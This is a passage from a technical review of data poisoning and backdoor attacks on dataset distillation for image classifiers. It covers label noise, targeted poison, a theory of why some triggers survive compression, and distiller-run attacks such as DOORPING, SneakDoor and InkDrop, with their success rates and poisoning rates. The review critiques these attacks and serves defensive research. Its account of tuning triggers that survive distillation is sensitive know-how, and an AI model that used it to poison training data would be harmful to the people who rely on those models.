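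The random real images are the control that the trigger experiments lacked. At 1,000 images per class and 40% random label errors, they gave 43.1% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for DATM. Using a smaller dataset therefore doesn't remove the effect of bad labels by itself, and distillation must filter out some of that effect. These results don't show whether distillation also filters out triggers.

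Class-to-class errors did more damage than would be expected from their nominal rates. Under the 2024 paper's rules for CIFAR-10, they affect only five of the ten classes. If the 2026 tests used the same rules, a rate of 40% left about 20% of all labels wrong, so the fair comparison is with 20% random errors. Accuracy was 5 points lower with class-to-class errors than with random ones for full-data training (71.1% versus 76.1%), and more than 10 points lower for DATM at 1,000 images per class (71.4% versus 81.9%). For DANCE at 50 images, it was only about 2 points lower, so the extra harm isn't always large.

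On CIFAR-100, the class-to-class errors affect every class, and distillation still helped a little. At a 40% error rate, training on the full data gave 33.0% accuracy, and DATM with 100 images per class gave 36.0%. With random errors at the same rate, the scores were 39.9% and 44.4%. Correct labels were still a 60% majority in each class, which may be why the distilled sets kept an advantage. With human errors at this rate, however, none of the existing methods beat the full data's 44.4% with 10 or 50 images per class, though DATM came within half a point at 50.

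The baseline in these tests is ordinary training on the noisy labels. Stopping that training before the network memorises the wrong labels might recover some of the same accuracy without distillation.

### When the full data wins

Kim and Song (2025) got much worse results from distillation in *Robust Dataset Condensation using Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They used a larger network, ResNet-18, and distilled with IDM, the improved form of distribution matching. Their class-to-class errors changed labels to the next class in CIFAR-10's list, such as from horse to ship. In the table, "lost" is the drop in accuracy caused by the errors, as a share of the accuracy with correct labels.

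| Label errors | Full data, accuracy | Lost | IDM, 50 images per class, accuracy | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | – | 60.2% | – |
| Random, 20% | 84.0% | 12% | 56.5% | 6% |
| Random, 40% | 64.8% | 32% | 45.6% | 24% |
| Class-to-class, 20% | 81.4% | 15% | 47.6% | 21% |
| Class-to-class, 40% | 58.8% | 38% | 34.9% | 42% |

Training on the full noisy data gave higher accuracy than training on the distilled set in every row. But relative to the accuracy each reached with correct labels, the distilled set lost less than the full data from random errors and more from consistent ones, as the arithmetic predicts. This pattern was weaker for Acc-DD, a gradient-matching method that Kim and Song tested at ten images per class. With Acc-DD, 40% class-to-class errors removed 38% of the accuracy, the same share as in full-data training.

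When Acc-DD distilled data in which 40% of horses were labeled "ship", some of the synthetic ship images had horse-like legs.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. With 40% random label errors, full-data accuracy was about the same in both papers, at 64.8% and 66.2%. Accuracy on the distilled sets differed by about 20 points, and IDM with ResNet-18 reached only 60.2% even with correct labels. A distilled set can beat noisy full data only if the distillation method is accurate enough with correct labels, so it is too general to say that distillation removes label noise.

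### Discounting examples that look wrong

Kim and Song used DivideMix, an established method for learning from noisy labels, to clean the labels before distilling. With 40% random errors, this raised IDM's accuracy from 45.6% to 59.3%, almost the score with correct labels. With 40% class-to-class errors, it raised accuracy only from 34.9% to 38.6%. Their own method, which separates trustworthy examples from suspect ones during distillation, reached 55.6% on the class-to-class errors, still below the 58.8% from training on the full dataset with the same errors.

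Wu and colleagues also built the sorting into distillation. Their method, Trust-Aware Diversion, divides examples into trusted and untrusted groups by how badly the network fits them, with a separate threshold for each class. It uses only the trusted group to train the networks whose trajectories the synthetic images must match. It then relabels untrusted images by comparing them with the most reliable trusted ones, so that distillation can use them too. On CIFAR-10 with 40% class-to-class errors and 50 images per class, DATM's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 65.1% with the sorting alone and to 70.7% with the complete method.

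Chen and colleagues measured 64.0% for unmodified DATM in nominally the same test, nine points higher than Wu and colleagues did. Gains from such methods therefore depend heavily on how well the experimenter ran the baseline. Wu and colleagues also give no score for training on the full data with noisy labels, so their results show an improvement over ordinary distillation but not whether distillation beats training on the full data.

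Chen and colleagues weight examples instead of dividing them into two groups. An example gets less weight if the network learns it late or forgets it early, or if its label disagrees with those of similar images. They also fine-tune the reference networks on the most trusted examples. At 1,000 images per class and 40% label errors, the method added 4.7 points to DATM's accuracy when the errors were random and 3.6 when they were consistent from class to class, which again proved harder to remove.

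### A contributor who chooses the errors

Random mislabelling is a poor choice for an attacker, especially if the victim uses a good distillation method. Relabelling one class as a similar one does more harm per wrong label, and distillation can carry the confusion between the two classes into the synthetic images.

However, the experiments don't test a realistic attack. At least 9% of the labels were wrong in every experiment, and in most it was 20% or 40%, while a contributor who controls 1% of CIFAR-10 has only 500 images. If all 500 are horses labelled "ship", a tenth of the horses have wrong labels, but the other 4,500 are still labelled correctly. The wrong labels might be enough to cause a model to misclassify unusual horses, but the reported scores couldn't reveal this because they average over all classes. A 20-point fall in accuracy on horses would lower the overall figure by only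 2 points.

Work outside distillation suggests testing whether poison harms particular classes. *AntiFLipper* (2025) describes earlier federated learning experiments in which a minority of participants lowered accuracy on the classes whose labels they flipped. None of the distillation studies included an attacker who mislabeled the most damaging images or knew how the filters selected trusted data.

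Consistent patterns can also affect distillation when they arise by accident. *Exploring the Impact of Dataset Bias on Dataset Distillation* (2024) used two deliberately biased datasets and found that the bias influenced the distilled sets in most cases. But at extreme levels of bias, the synthetic sets outperformed the originals, and the paper doesn't establish why. A contributor who skews the data therefore can't be sure whether distillation will strengthen or weaken the effect.

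### Poison that lowers accuracy overall

Attackers can also damage a model by altering the images. There is little direct evidence of how this affects distilled sets. In *RDM-DC*, Zheng and Li (2023) tried such attacks on distribution matching and found that poisoning about 1% of the data did not lower accuracy. They suggest that so few examples can't shift the average features far enough. But 1% may be too little to lower accuracy in full-data training either, so this is weak evidence that distillation protects against these attacks.

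To make *unlearnable data*, someone slightly changes every image in a dataset and leaves all the labels correct. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) gives a typical limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255 for each pixel. Owners usually do this so they can publish pictures without letting others train useful models on them. *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering* (2024) notes that in several versions, a straight boundary can almost separate the patterns added to different classes. A network can then use the patterns as a shortcut and learn little about the objects.

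There appears to be no published test of distilling unlearnable data. The label-noise studies can't substitute for one, because they depend on good examples outnumbering bad ones, and unlearnable data has no wrong labels and often no unaltered images. Making data unlearnable also requires control of nearly the whole dataset, which a data owner has but a typical contributor doesn't.

### Poison aimed at one input

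Targeted poisoning makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer for one input, the target, such as a specific photograph, while it handles other inputs normally. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) showed that this doesn't require wrong labels. The attacker alters correctly labelled images so that a network's internal features for them resemble its features for the target. A model trained on these images then tends to put the target in their class. Experimenters measure success by the share of attempts in which the target gets the wrong answer, which differs from the attack success rate for a backdoor.

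Zheng and Li tested poison without a trigger on sets distilled with DM, the basic form of distribution matching. They used an existing attack designed for ordinary training and their own, which imitates the way DM compares features. Both could make models trained on the distilled set misclassify the target, even at small poisoning rates. Their own attack worked better, so knowing how someone will distil the data helps a contributor who poisons it, but isn't necessary.

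This poison survives the averaging that usually erases a small white square. Zheng and Li argue that a small shift in a class's average features hardly affects overall accuracy but can be enough to change the answer for one input. Targeted poison can be fitted to a single photograph, which is easier than making a fixed trigger work on almost any image that carries it.

The poisoned images needn't be especially subtle. If 1% of a dataset's images are visibly altered, an inspector who checks 50 at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the altered ones. Zheng and Li also modified DM's averaging step to reduce the influence of poisoned examples, which cut the attacks' success to 0% with a mild loss of accuracy.

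The main finding from these tests is that plain DM doesn't reliably remove targeted poison. Whether a distilled set is easier or harder to attack than full data is a separate question, and answering it requires testing the same poison and targets on both. An attacker could also target one input by changing only labels. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) defines a useful measure of robustness to this attack, the smallest number of label changes that gives the attacker the desired answer on one test example. The paper covers simple linear classifiers, and none of the distillation studies here measured that number before and after compression.

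## A theory of why some triggers survive distillation

In most tests, distillation erased a trigger made of a four-pixel square, but a faint white overlay kept working on most images. Chung and colleagues proposed the first theory of why some triggers survive. It covers only kernel inducing points, a method whose exact formula let them split the attacker's error into parts. They used the theory to design two triggers, and both did very well under that method. But the theorems are weaker than they look, and the success of small triggers mostly disappears when an ordinary network trains on the same distilled images.

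### Regression on similarities

A *kernel* is a formula $k(x,x')$ that scores how alike two images are. Kernel regression classifies a new image by comparing it with every training image and letting the most similar ones count most. Write $X$ for the $N$ training images and $Y$ for their labels, with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other. The class scores for a new image $x$ are

$$f(x)^{\top}=k(x,X)\,\big[k(X,X)+N\lambda I\big]^{-1}\,Y.$$

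The row $k(x,X)$ holds the similarities between the new image and the training images, and the table $k(X,X)$ holds the similarities among the training images. Inverting that table keeps ten near-identical photographs from counting as ten independent examples. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of regularisation, which stops the model from fitting every label exactly.

Chung and colleagues measure the similarity between images with the *neural tangent kernel* of a three-layer network. With this kernel, the formula imitates training an infinitely wide version of that network. In kernel inducing points, Nguyen and colleagues apply the formula to the distilled images and adjust those images until the resulting model's squared error on the real data is small.

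Chung and colleagues plant a backdoor by distilling a mixture of $N_A$ clean images and $N_B$ triggered ones. They make a triggered copy of every clean image but don't state the ratio in which they mix the two kinds. Their pseudocode appears to draw equal numbers of each at every step, which would be a poisoning rate of 50%. Someone running the distillation could easily poison data at that rate, but hardly anyone who only contributes data could.

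### Three parts of the attacker's error

Let $f_D$ be the model that the formula gives for the whole poisoned dataset, without distillation. In the paper's analysis, the distilled model's average squared error on new triggered images is at most

$$\frac{N_A+N_B}{N_B}\,\big(\text{conflict loss}+\text{projection loss}\big)+\text{generalisation gap}.$$

*Conflict loss* is the average squared error of $f_D$ on the poisoned training data. It is high when clean and triggered examples have similar images but different labels. Suppose the data contain ten copies of a frog image, nine labelled "frog" and one, with a patch added, labelled "aeroplane". If the kernel treats the patched and unpatched images as identical, the best prediction is 0.9 for "frog" and 0.1 for "aeroplane", which leaves an average squared error of 0.18. If the kernel can easily detect the trigger, the conflict disappears because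 $f_D$ can give the patched image a different prediction.

*Projection loss* is the average squared difference between $f_D$ and the closest model that a distilled set of the chosen size can produce. Chung and colleagues compare it to the information lost in condensing a 10,000-word article into a 100-word abstract. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between the model's error on new triggered images and on those in the training data.

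The fraction at the front is the inverse of the poisoning rate, so it is 100 at a rate of 1% and 2 at a rate of 50%. It is needed because the two losses are averages over the whole mixture, and in the worst case all of the error falls on the triggered images. Strictly, the losses also need a factor of two unless $\lambda$ is zero, because the square of a sum can exceed the sum of the squares, but this correction doesn't change the reasoning.

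### What each theorem bounds

With $K$ short for $k(X,X)$ and $N$ for the total number of images in the mixture, the first theorem limits the conflict loss to

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\operatorname{Tr}\big[I-K(K+N\lambda I)^{-1}\big]\Big)^{2}\,\|Y\|^{2}.$$

The trace $\operatorname{Tr}$, the sum of a table's diagonal entries, is small when the kernel distinguishes all the images and $\lambda$ is small. Near-duplicates and stronger regularisation increase it. Labels affect the bound only through $\|Y\|^2$, which equals $N$ however the attacker labels the images. The bound is therefore the same whether two near-identical images have matching or contradictory labels, so it doesn't measure the conflict it is supposed to limit. To design triggers, Chung and colleagues instead compute the conflict loss exactly, which takes about as much computation as the bound.

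For the projection loss, they ask how well the synthetic images can stand in for each real one. If $\alpha_i$ is the weight of real image $x_i$ in the full model $f_D$, the second theorem gives the limit

$$\sum_i\min_{X_S}\frac{\|\alpha_i\|^2}{N}\,\big\|k(X,x_i)-k(X,X_S)\,k(X_S,X_S)^{-1}k(X_S,x_i)\big\|^2.$$

The long expression on the right is the part of $x_i$'s similarities to the training data that the synthetic images $X_S$ can't reproduce. It should be small if the data, including the triggered images, are simple enough for a few images to summarise.

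As printed, this theorem can't be correct. The minimum is inside the sum, which allows a different synthetic set for every real image. A set that contains $x_i$ reproduces it perfectly, so every term is zero, and the theorem would imply that compression never loses anything. A valid version uses one synthetic set for the whole sum and multiplies the result by $N$, which makes it very loose. This mistake doesn't affect the trigger design because the design uses a single fixed set.

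The third theorem limits the generalisation gap. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is no larger than

$$2\hat{\mathfrak R}+3L\,\Gamma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N_B}}.$$

Here $\hat{\mathfrak R}$ measures how well models of this type could fit random noise, and Chung and colleagues set it aside because the standard limits on it don't depend on the trigger. $L$ caps how fast the squared error can change with the input, and $\Gamma$ is the largest distance between any two triggered images. The attacker can shrink the bound by enlarging the trigger, which reduces $\Gamma$ because pixels under an opaque patch are the same in every image and add nothing to the distance. Using more triggered images also shrinks the bound, but slowly, since a hundred times as many make the last term ten times smaller.

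### Enlarging the patch

*Simple-trigger*, the first of the two designs, follows directly from the third theorem. Its patch is as large as the image, and white by default because the theorem does not restrict the pattern. Chung and colleagues tested white squares of increasing size on CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs of GTSRB, at 10 and 50 distilled images per class. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. The second column gives the share of the original spread that remains with each trigger, calculated for an all-black and an all-white image, the pair that differs most.

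| Trigger | Spread left | CIFAR-10, 100 distilled images | CIFAR-10, 500 | GTSRB, 430 | GTSRB, 2,150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 square | 99.8% | 65.7 | 82.4 | 74.1 | 76.8 |
| 4×4 square | 99.2% | 90.6 | 92.9 | 81.5 | 81.9 |
| 8×8 square | 96.8% | 98.3 | 98.2 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| 16×16 square | 86.6% | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 98.9 |
| 32×32 square | 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| White overlay at 30% strength | 70% | 75.9 | 75.8 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
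| Relax-trigger at 30% strength | 70% | 100 | 100 | 95.3 | 95.1 |

Larger squares did work better, and they barely reduced clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 100 distilled images, clean accuracy stayed between 41.5% and 41.8%, compared with 42.6% for an unpoisoned set. Liu and colleagues had found that larger triggers lowered clean accuracy under other distillation methods, and this difference was one reason for developing the theory.

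The spread doesn't explain the pattern. Going from a 2×2 to a 4×4 square raised success by 25 percentage points in the smaller CIFAR-10 set, while the spread fell by about 0.5%. At 8×8, success was 98% and the spread had shrunk by only 3%. The white overlay is even harder to reconcile with the theorem. It leaves less spread than the 16×16 square, which should help the attacker, but its success rate is 24 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 36 points lower on GTSRB.

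Conflict loss seems to explain simple-trigger's success better than a smaller generalisation gap does. A larger opaque square makes triggered images easier for the kernel to separate from clean ones, so their labels conflict less. Liu and Du nevertheless repeat the original generalisation-gap explanation in their survey.

The 32×32 result is weak evidence about generalisation, since the model only has to memorise one white image, and a single run can only score 0% or 100%. When Chung and colleagues trained a residual network on the 430 distilled traffic signs, the average was 66.7% with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two complete successes and one complete failure would give.

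They also tried larger images, 128 pixels wide, from ten ImageNet classes. Both triggers succeeded 100% of the time, but clean accuracy was only 15% to 17%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

### Optimising a faint pattern in advance

The other design, *relax-trigger*, is a tuned trigger that covers the whole image at 30% strength, so the picture underneath stays visible. If $x_a$ is the clean image and $\tau$ is the pattern, each triggered image is $x_b=0.7\,x_a+0.3\,\tau$. Chung and colleagues write that this reduces the spread to 0.3 of the original. Their own formula gives 0.7, because the pattern cancels when one triggered image is subtracted from another, leaving $0.7\,(x_a-x_a')$. The corrected figure strengthens their argument that a faint trigger can't do much about the generalisation gap and has to reduce the other two losses.

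They therefore distil the clean data first and keep the result as a fixed reference. They then optimise the pattern to jointly lower the conflict loss and the part of the poisoned data that the reference set can't reproduce. A pattern that keeps both low should let the backdoor fit into a distilled set much like the one clean data would have produced. Finally, they poison the raw data and run an unmodified distillation.

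With ten images per class, replacing the plain white trigger with the optimised pattern raised attack success from 75.9% to 100% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 95.3% on GTSRB. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.7% on GTSRB. This is the best evidence for the theory because the two triggers cover the same pixels at the same strength and leave the same spread, so the improvement must come from the pattern itself.

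The evidence is still indirect. Chung and colleagues don't report the conflict or projection loss of any trigger, and they always optimise the two together. Another explanation is that the optimised pattern is easier for any model to recognise. When they trained a convolutional network on the full poisoned data, relax-trigger succeeded 99.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.5% for the white overlay, so some of its advantage is unrelated to compression.

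In the same test, distillation gave almost none of the protection against relax-trigger that it gave against the plain white overlay. On CIFAR-10, relax-trigger's success rate was 99.8% with full-data training and 100% after distillation. On GTSRB, the rates were 99.8% and 95.3%. The full-data and distilled results come from different models, as they did for the white overlay.

An attacker can finish optimising relax-trigger before distillation begins. With DOORPING, the earlier tuned trigger by Liu and colleagues, the distiller has to keep adjusting the trigger during distillation. A contributor could in principle optimise relax-trigger on a public copy of the data and then use it. We don't know whether it would work if the contributor poisoned only the 1% or so of the data they might control, because Chung and colleagues didn't vary the poisoning rate.

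### The same images, a different model

The results in the table above all come from the kernel formula, which few people would use as their final model. Chung and colleagues also trained a residual network (ResNet) on the same distilled images, as the baseline for their tests of defences. The table below compares the attack success rates in per cent.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, 100 images, kernel | ResNet | GTSRB, 2,150 images, kernel | ResNet |
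|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 square | 65.7 | 14.0 | 76.8 | 1.0 |
| 4×4 square | 90.6 | 25.3 | 81.9 | 1.1 |
| 8×8 square | 98.3 | 13.4 | 90.5 | 8.1 |
| 16×16 square | 99.9 | 81.3 | 98.9 | 70.1 |
| 32×32 square | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Relax-trigger | 100 | 42.1 | 95.1 | 65.3 |

The small squares hardly worked on the network. On CIFAR-10 this could be because the network learned little overall, since its clean accuracy was only 23% to 29%. That can't be the reason on GTSRB, where the network classified 72% of clean signs correctly with the 2×2 square, slightly more than the kernel model's 71%. The attack still succeeded only 1.0% of the time, which is no better than chance with 43 classes.

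So the backdoor in the distilled signs worked on the kernel but not on the network. A user who trains a residual network on such a set would be fairly safe from a small fixed trigger. The 16×16 square and relax-trigger, however, often kept working. On CIFAR-10, relax-trigger's success on the network rose from 42% with 100 distilled images to 91% with 500.

An appendix reports much better transfer to small convolutional networks, including 81.8% success for relax-trigger with 100 CIFAR-10 images. But it also lists 96% clean accuracy for a network trained on 500 synthetic images. The paper's convolutional network reached about 70% on the full dataset, so that test probably contains an error, and its success rates are weak evidence.

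### How far the bounds reach

The bounds are too loose to guarantee any of the measured success rates. With labels made of ones and zeros, every misclassified image has a squared error of at least 0.5. A model with 42% clean accuracy gets 58% of clean images wrong, so its average squared error on them is at least 0.29. The bound multiplies the mixture's average error, which includes these clean errors, by the inverse of the poisoning rate. At 1% poisoning, the limit on the triggered error is therefore at least $100\times0.99\times0.29$, or about 29, whereas a model that outputs zero for every class has an error of only 1.

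Even if half the images had triggers, the limit would be at least 0.29, which can't rule out an attack that fails 58% of the time. The formulas are best seen as a guide to designing triggers, and relax-trigger is some evidence that they are useful for this.

The theory is also limited because a low upper bound on the attacker's error guarantees that the backdoor works, but a high one doesn't show that it fails. The theory can therefore help explain why some triggers survive, but it can't show that a four-pixel square in 1% of the data will disappear. Proving that distillation protects against a trigger would take a lower bound on the attacker's error, and nobody appears to have proved one for any distillation method.

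The same problem limits how far the analysis can compare distillation with full-data training. Distillation adds a term, the projection loss, to the upper bound on the attacker's error, but a higher bound doesn't mean a higher error. The white overlay lost 20 to 37 points of success after distillation, which fits the higher bound, but relax-trigger lost nothing on CIFAR-10.

Applying the theory to other distillation methods requires further extrapolation. Chung and colleagues found that simple-trigger had a success rate of 83% with FRePo. FRePo is fairly similar to the method the theory covers, since, as *Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression* explains, it trains only a network's last layer and so also predicts by kernel regression. With distribution matching (DM), which doesn't use kernel regression, simple-trigger had a success rate of 77% on CIFAR-10, and relax-trigger no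 longer outperformed it.

Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) later got less favourable results in *SNEAKDOOR*, where they ran simple-trigger at 50 images per class with four other distillation methods. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 59% of the time with DM, 66% with gradient matching and 67% with DataDAM, but only 14% with IDM. On the house numbers of SVHN and the photographs of STL-10, its success rate was between 9.6% and 11.4% with every method, which is chance level. They must have used a translucent version, because an opaque one can't produce such scores consistently. So a trigger that covers the whole image can fail completely with methods the theory doesn't describe.

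Other theoretical work makes it doubtful that compression protects against backdoors in general. *On the Size and Approximation Error of Distilled Sets* (2023) proves that, for kernels that depend only on the difference between two images, there is a small distilled set that gives nearly the same solution as the full data. The required size grows almost in proportion to the "effective degrees of freedom", roughly the number of independent patterns the model uses. If a distilled set reproduces the full model closely enough, it will also reproduce that model's backdoor.

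However, the neural tangent kernel isn't of that type, and a distilled set that is close on average can still lose a rare trigger. The proof also shows only that a suitable set exists, not that an algorithm will find it. *Provable and Efficient Dataset Distillation for Kernel Ridge Regression* (Chen, Huang and Weng, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm that outperforms kernel inducing points for some kernels, but it focuses on efficiency, not attacks.

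### Bounds on how visible a backdoor is

The theory in *SNEAKDOOR* is about stealth. The attacker, who also distills the data, adds a different faint pattern to each image of one class and relabels those images as the target class. Yang and colleagues aim to show that the poisoned data, and the set distilled from them, stay close to their clean versions.

Their argument starts with an image's features, the numbers a network computes from it. They assume that a change to the pixels can alter the features by at most $L_f$ times the size of the change. If $\varepsilon$ caps the pattern and $\alpha$ scales it down, the trigger moves an image's features by no more than $L_f\alpha\varepsilon$. Before that, the image was at most some distance $\delta$ from the nearest clean image of the target class. If a share $\rho$ of the images in that class are triggered, the average distance to the nearest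 clean target image is at most

$$\rho\,(L_f\alpha\varepsilon+\delta).$$

Weakening the pattern doesn't reduce this limit to zero. Even with no pattern, it is $\rho\delta$, because the relabelled images show objects that don't match their new labels.

A second theorem concerns the distilled sets. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between two sets' average features, and states that

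$$\mathrm{MMD}(S_{\text{clean}},S_{\text{poisoned}})\le\frac{L_f^2\,\rho\,(L_f\alpha\varepsilon+\delta)}{\lambda\mu_R}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of an extra penalty in the distillation objective, and $\mu_R$ measures how sharply that penalty curves. Yang and colleagues' own formula for plain distribution matching has no such penalty, and the limit grows towards infinity as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

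The proof also wrongly treats the distance to the *nearest* clean image as a limit on the distance between the two *averages*. Suppose one feature takes values spread evenly from 0 to 10 in clean images and is always 10 in triggered ones. Every triggered image then has a clean neighbour at distance zero, but the averages are 5 apart. The theorem may hold under stronger assumptions, but the stated ones aren't enough. Yang and colleagues also don't estimate $L_f$, $\delta$ or $\mu_R$, so neither limit has a numerical value that an inspector could compare with a real dataset.

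Neither theorem establishes whether the attack works, since a distilled set that is nearly identical to a clean one might have lost the backdoor. In their experiments on STL-10, weaker patterns were harder to see but less effective. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the success rate from 78% to 97% with DM and from 54% to 98% with IDM. Adding more triggered images also increased it. With DataDAM, the success rate was 51% with one triggered image for every ten clean images in the target class, and 99% with one for every two.

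## Attacks by whoever runs the distillation

A distiller has access to the raw data, the unfinished synthetic images and the networks that shape them, and so can adjust a trigger until it survives compression and works. In published tests, such attacks usually succeed more than 95% of the time and only slightly reduce accuracy on clean data. But the two newest attacks were tested without a control that would show how much of their success comes from the poisoned data. A dishonest supplier of ordinary data could probably do about as well.

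### A trigger that keeps up with the images

NaiveAttack's white square stays the same while the synthetic images and the networks change in every round of distillation, so a pattern that strongly activates one network may have little effect on the next. Liu and colleagues designed DOORPING to avoid this problem. The trigger is still a 2×2 square in the bottom right corner, but in every round the distiller recolours it to strongly activate the current network. The distiller then adds the new square to 1% of the raw images, labels those images as the target class, and runs the usual distillation step. Liu and colleagues report that a trigger optimised only once loses its effect after several rounds.

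The table gives DOORPING's attack success rate in per cent at ten images per class, in the same sixteen settings as the NaiveAttack tests.

| Distillation method and network | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, AlexNet | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.0 |
| Original method, small convolutional network | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient matching, AlexNet | 100 | 100 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
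| Gradient matching, small convolutional network | 100 | 100 | 98.1 | 100 |

Success was above 95% in fourteen settings. The white square's success rate stayed near chance in eleven of them, although its size, position and poisoning rate were the same, so the difference comes from tuning four pixels. The two lowest scores varied between runs, with standard deviations of 15 and 18 percentage points, but both rose to 100% when Liu and colleagues poisoned more of the raw data. A distiller has little reason to keep the poisoning rate low to avoid detection, since nobody else sees the raw data after the attack, but a higher rate can lower clean accuracy. With AlexNet and gradient matching on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 36.4% to 32.5% as the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 50%.

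At the usual 1% poisoning rate, the attack hardly affected clean accuracy. With the original method, AlexNet scored 63.5% on CIFAR-10 when trained on the poisoned distilled set and 64.9% when trained on an unpoisoned one. On SVHN, one poisoned set gave slightly better results than the unpoisoned one, but the difference was not statistically significant. On CIFAR-100, DOORPING succeeded more than 90% of the time in all four settings, against a chance level of 1%.

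The attack can fail when the customer trains a different network from the distiller's, or when gradient matching leaves only one image per class. It also seems to need plenty of raw data. When the distiller had only a fifth of STL-10, the success rate in one setting was 23.5%. However, this may be because adding the trigger to 1% of a smaller dataset produces fewer triggered images.

DOORPING did less well when Yang and colleagues used it as a baseline in *SNEAKDOOR*. With a small convolutional network and 50 images per class, its success rate ranged from 6% to 100%, depending on the dataset and distillation method. For gradient matching on STL-10 they measured 22.7%, while Liu and colleagues had measured 99.8% in nominally the same setting. At least one of the later figures is wrong, because *SNEAKDOOR* lists 8.9% for Tiny-ImageNet with IDM and *InkDrop* lists 100%, although the two papers'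 other shared results for DOORPING agree.

### Faint patterns for easily confused classes

A coloured square is easy to see on a test image. Liu and colleagues tried a version of DOORPING with a hard-to-see trigger, which usually beat NaiveAttack but never beat ordinary DOORPING. SneakDoor and InkDrop, from largely the same team, are designed to make the trigger faint without making the attack less successful. Yang and colleagues published SneakDoor at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 and posted it as a preprint in March 2026, the same month as InkDrop.

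Both attacks target classes that a model already tends to confuse. In SneakDoor, the distiller first distils the clean data, trains a stand-in network on the result and checks which mistake it makes most often. If that mistake is labelling cats as dogs, a second network, the *generator*, learns to produce a faint pattern for each cat picture that makes the stand-in label it a dog. The distiller then adds some of the altered cat pictures to the dog class and distils that class again.

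For a target class chosen by the attacker, InkDrop finds the most similar *source class*, the class whose images the trigger is meant to change. It uses only the source images that the stand-in network already scores as most like the target. It then trains the generator to make these images resemble the target class to the network, with as little visible change as possible.

In the main tests of SneakDoor, Yang and colleagues distilled each of five datasets with four methods, using a small convolutional network and 50 images per class. The attack success rate was between 97.3% and 100% in all 20 settings. They don't report clean accuracy for unpoisoned distilled sets, so the best available reference is NaiveAttack, which barely affects clean accuracy. SneakDoor's clean accuracy ranged from 2.3 points below NaiveAttack's to 2.0 points above it. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in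 ten classes, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time with DM and 94.3% with DataDAM.

InkDrop succeeded between 93.3% and 100% of the time in 15 comparable settings. Its clean accuracy was up to 4.5 points lower than NaiveAttack's. With three other target classes, its success rate was at least 91%.

Neither attack is much more successful than relax-trigger, the earlier tuned pattern that covers the whole image. Relax-trigger succeeded at least 94% of the time in 14 of the 15 settings tested in *InkDrop*. The paper's discussion lists relax-trigger as a failure on STL-10 with DM, with a success rate of 9.6%, but its results show a rate of 99.96% there, and the 9.6% belongs to simple-trigger. If the new attacks are an improvement, it must be in how well they are hidden.

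Choosing an easily confused pair of classes doesn't seem necessary for success either. When Yang and colleagues used SneakDoor on an arbitrary pair in CIFAR-10, the success rate was 99.5%, slightly higher than the 98.9% for the easily confused pair, although their text describes a slight fall. The easily confused pair did give higher clean accuracy (62.6%, compared with 59.1%) and fainter triggers.

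### What counts as a success, and how much poison it takes

The three attacks' success rates don't measure the same thing. Liu and colleagues count success over the whole test set, so a score of 100% means that DOORPING's square makes the model classify every test image as the target class, such as aeroplane. SneakDoor's generator learns to alter images of only one class, and the published scores suggest that Yang and colleagues tested it only on that class. The scores are consistent with tests on 1,000 images for CIFAR-10, 800 for STL-10 and 50 for Tiny-ImageNet, which are the numbers of test images per class in those datasets.

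A 99% success rate for SneakDoor then means that the model classifies 99% of cat images with the trigger as dogs. Cats are a tenth of CIFAR-10's test set, so SneakDoor has been shown to work on about a tenth as many images as DOORPING. NaiveAttack's scores in the same comparison are around 10%, as they would be if its square trigger had been tested on all ten classes, so the comparison probably mixes two different measures.

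InkDrop's test may have been much smaller. Its scores on STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet move in steps of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 test images, and those on CIFAR-10 suggest about 300. Even if all 30 attacks succeed, the true success rate could be as low as about 90%. If Yang and colleagues also picked test images that already resembled the target, the results would be weak evidence about typical images in the source class.

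The attacks also differ in poisoning rate. SneakDoor's rate is the number of triggered images relative to the number of clean images in the target class, and the main STL-10 tests apparently used one triggered image for every two clean ones. STL-10 has 500 training images per class, so the attacker adds 250 triggered images, about 5% of the whole poisoned dataset. DOORPING needs 1%. Yang and colleagues call SneakDoor's rate relatively high and list it as a limitation.

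For a fairer comparison, they also tried one triggered image for every ten clean ones in the target class, which is 50 images, or about 1% of the whole dataset. The triggered images then make up 9.1% of the target class, almost exactly the share in the earlier worked example of white squares on CIFAR-10. The success rate was 88% with DM, 82% with IDM, 79% with gradient matching and 51% with DataDAM. So averaging dilutes both kinds of poison about equally, but the tuned pattern often works where the white square fails.

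SneakDoor and InkDrop, like relax-trigger but unlike DOORPING, put altered images into the raw data before an ordinary distillation, so a contributor could also prepare those images in advance. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a contributor could plausibly supply 50 pictures.

| Attack | Trigger | Share of raw data altered | Test images | Attack success rate | Same triggers on a clean distilled model |
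|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOORPING | Four pixels, the same on every image | 1% | All classes | 69–100% | Unclear |
| SneakDoor | Faint pattern, different for each image | About 5% on STL-10 | Apparently one source class | 97–100% | Not reported |
| InkDrop | Faint pattern, different for each image | Not stated | Apparently 30 to 300 images on three datasets | 93–100% | Not reported |

### How faint the patterns are

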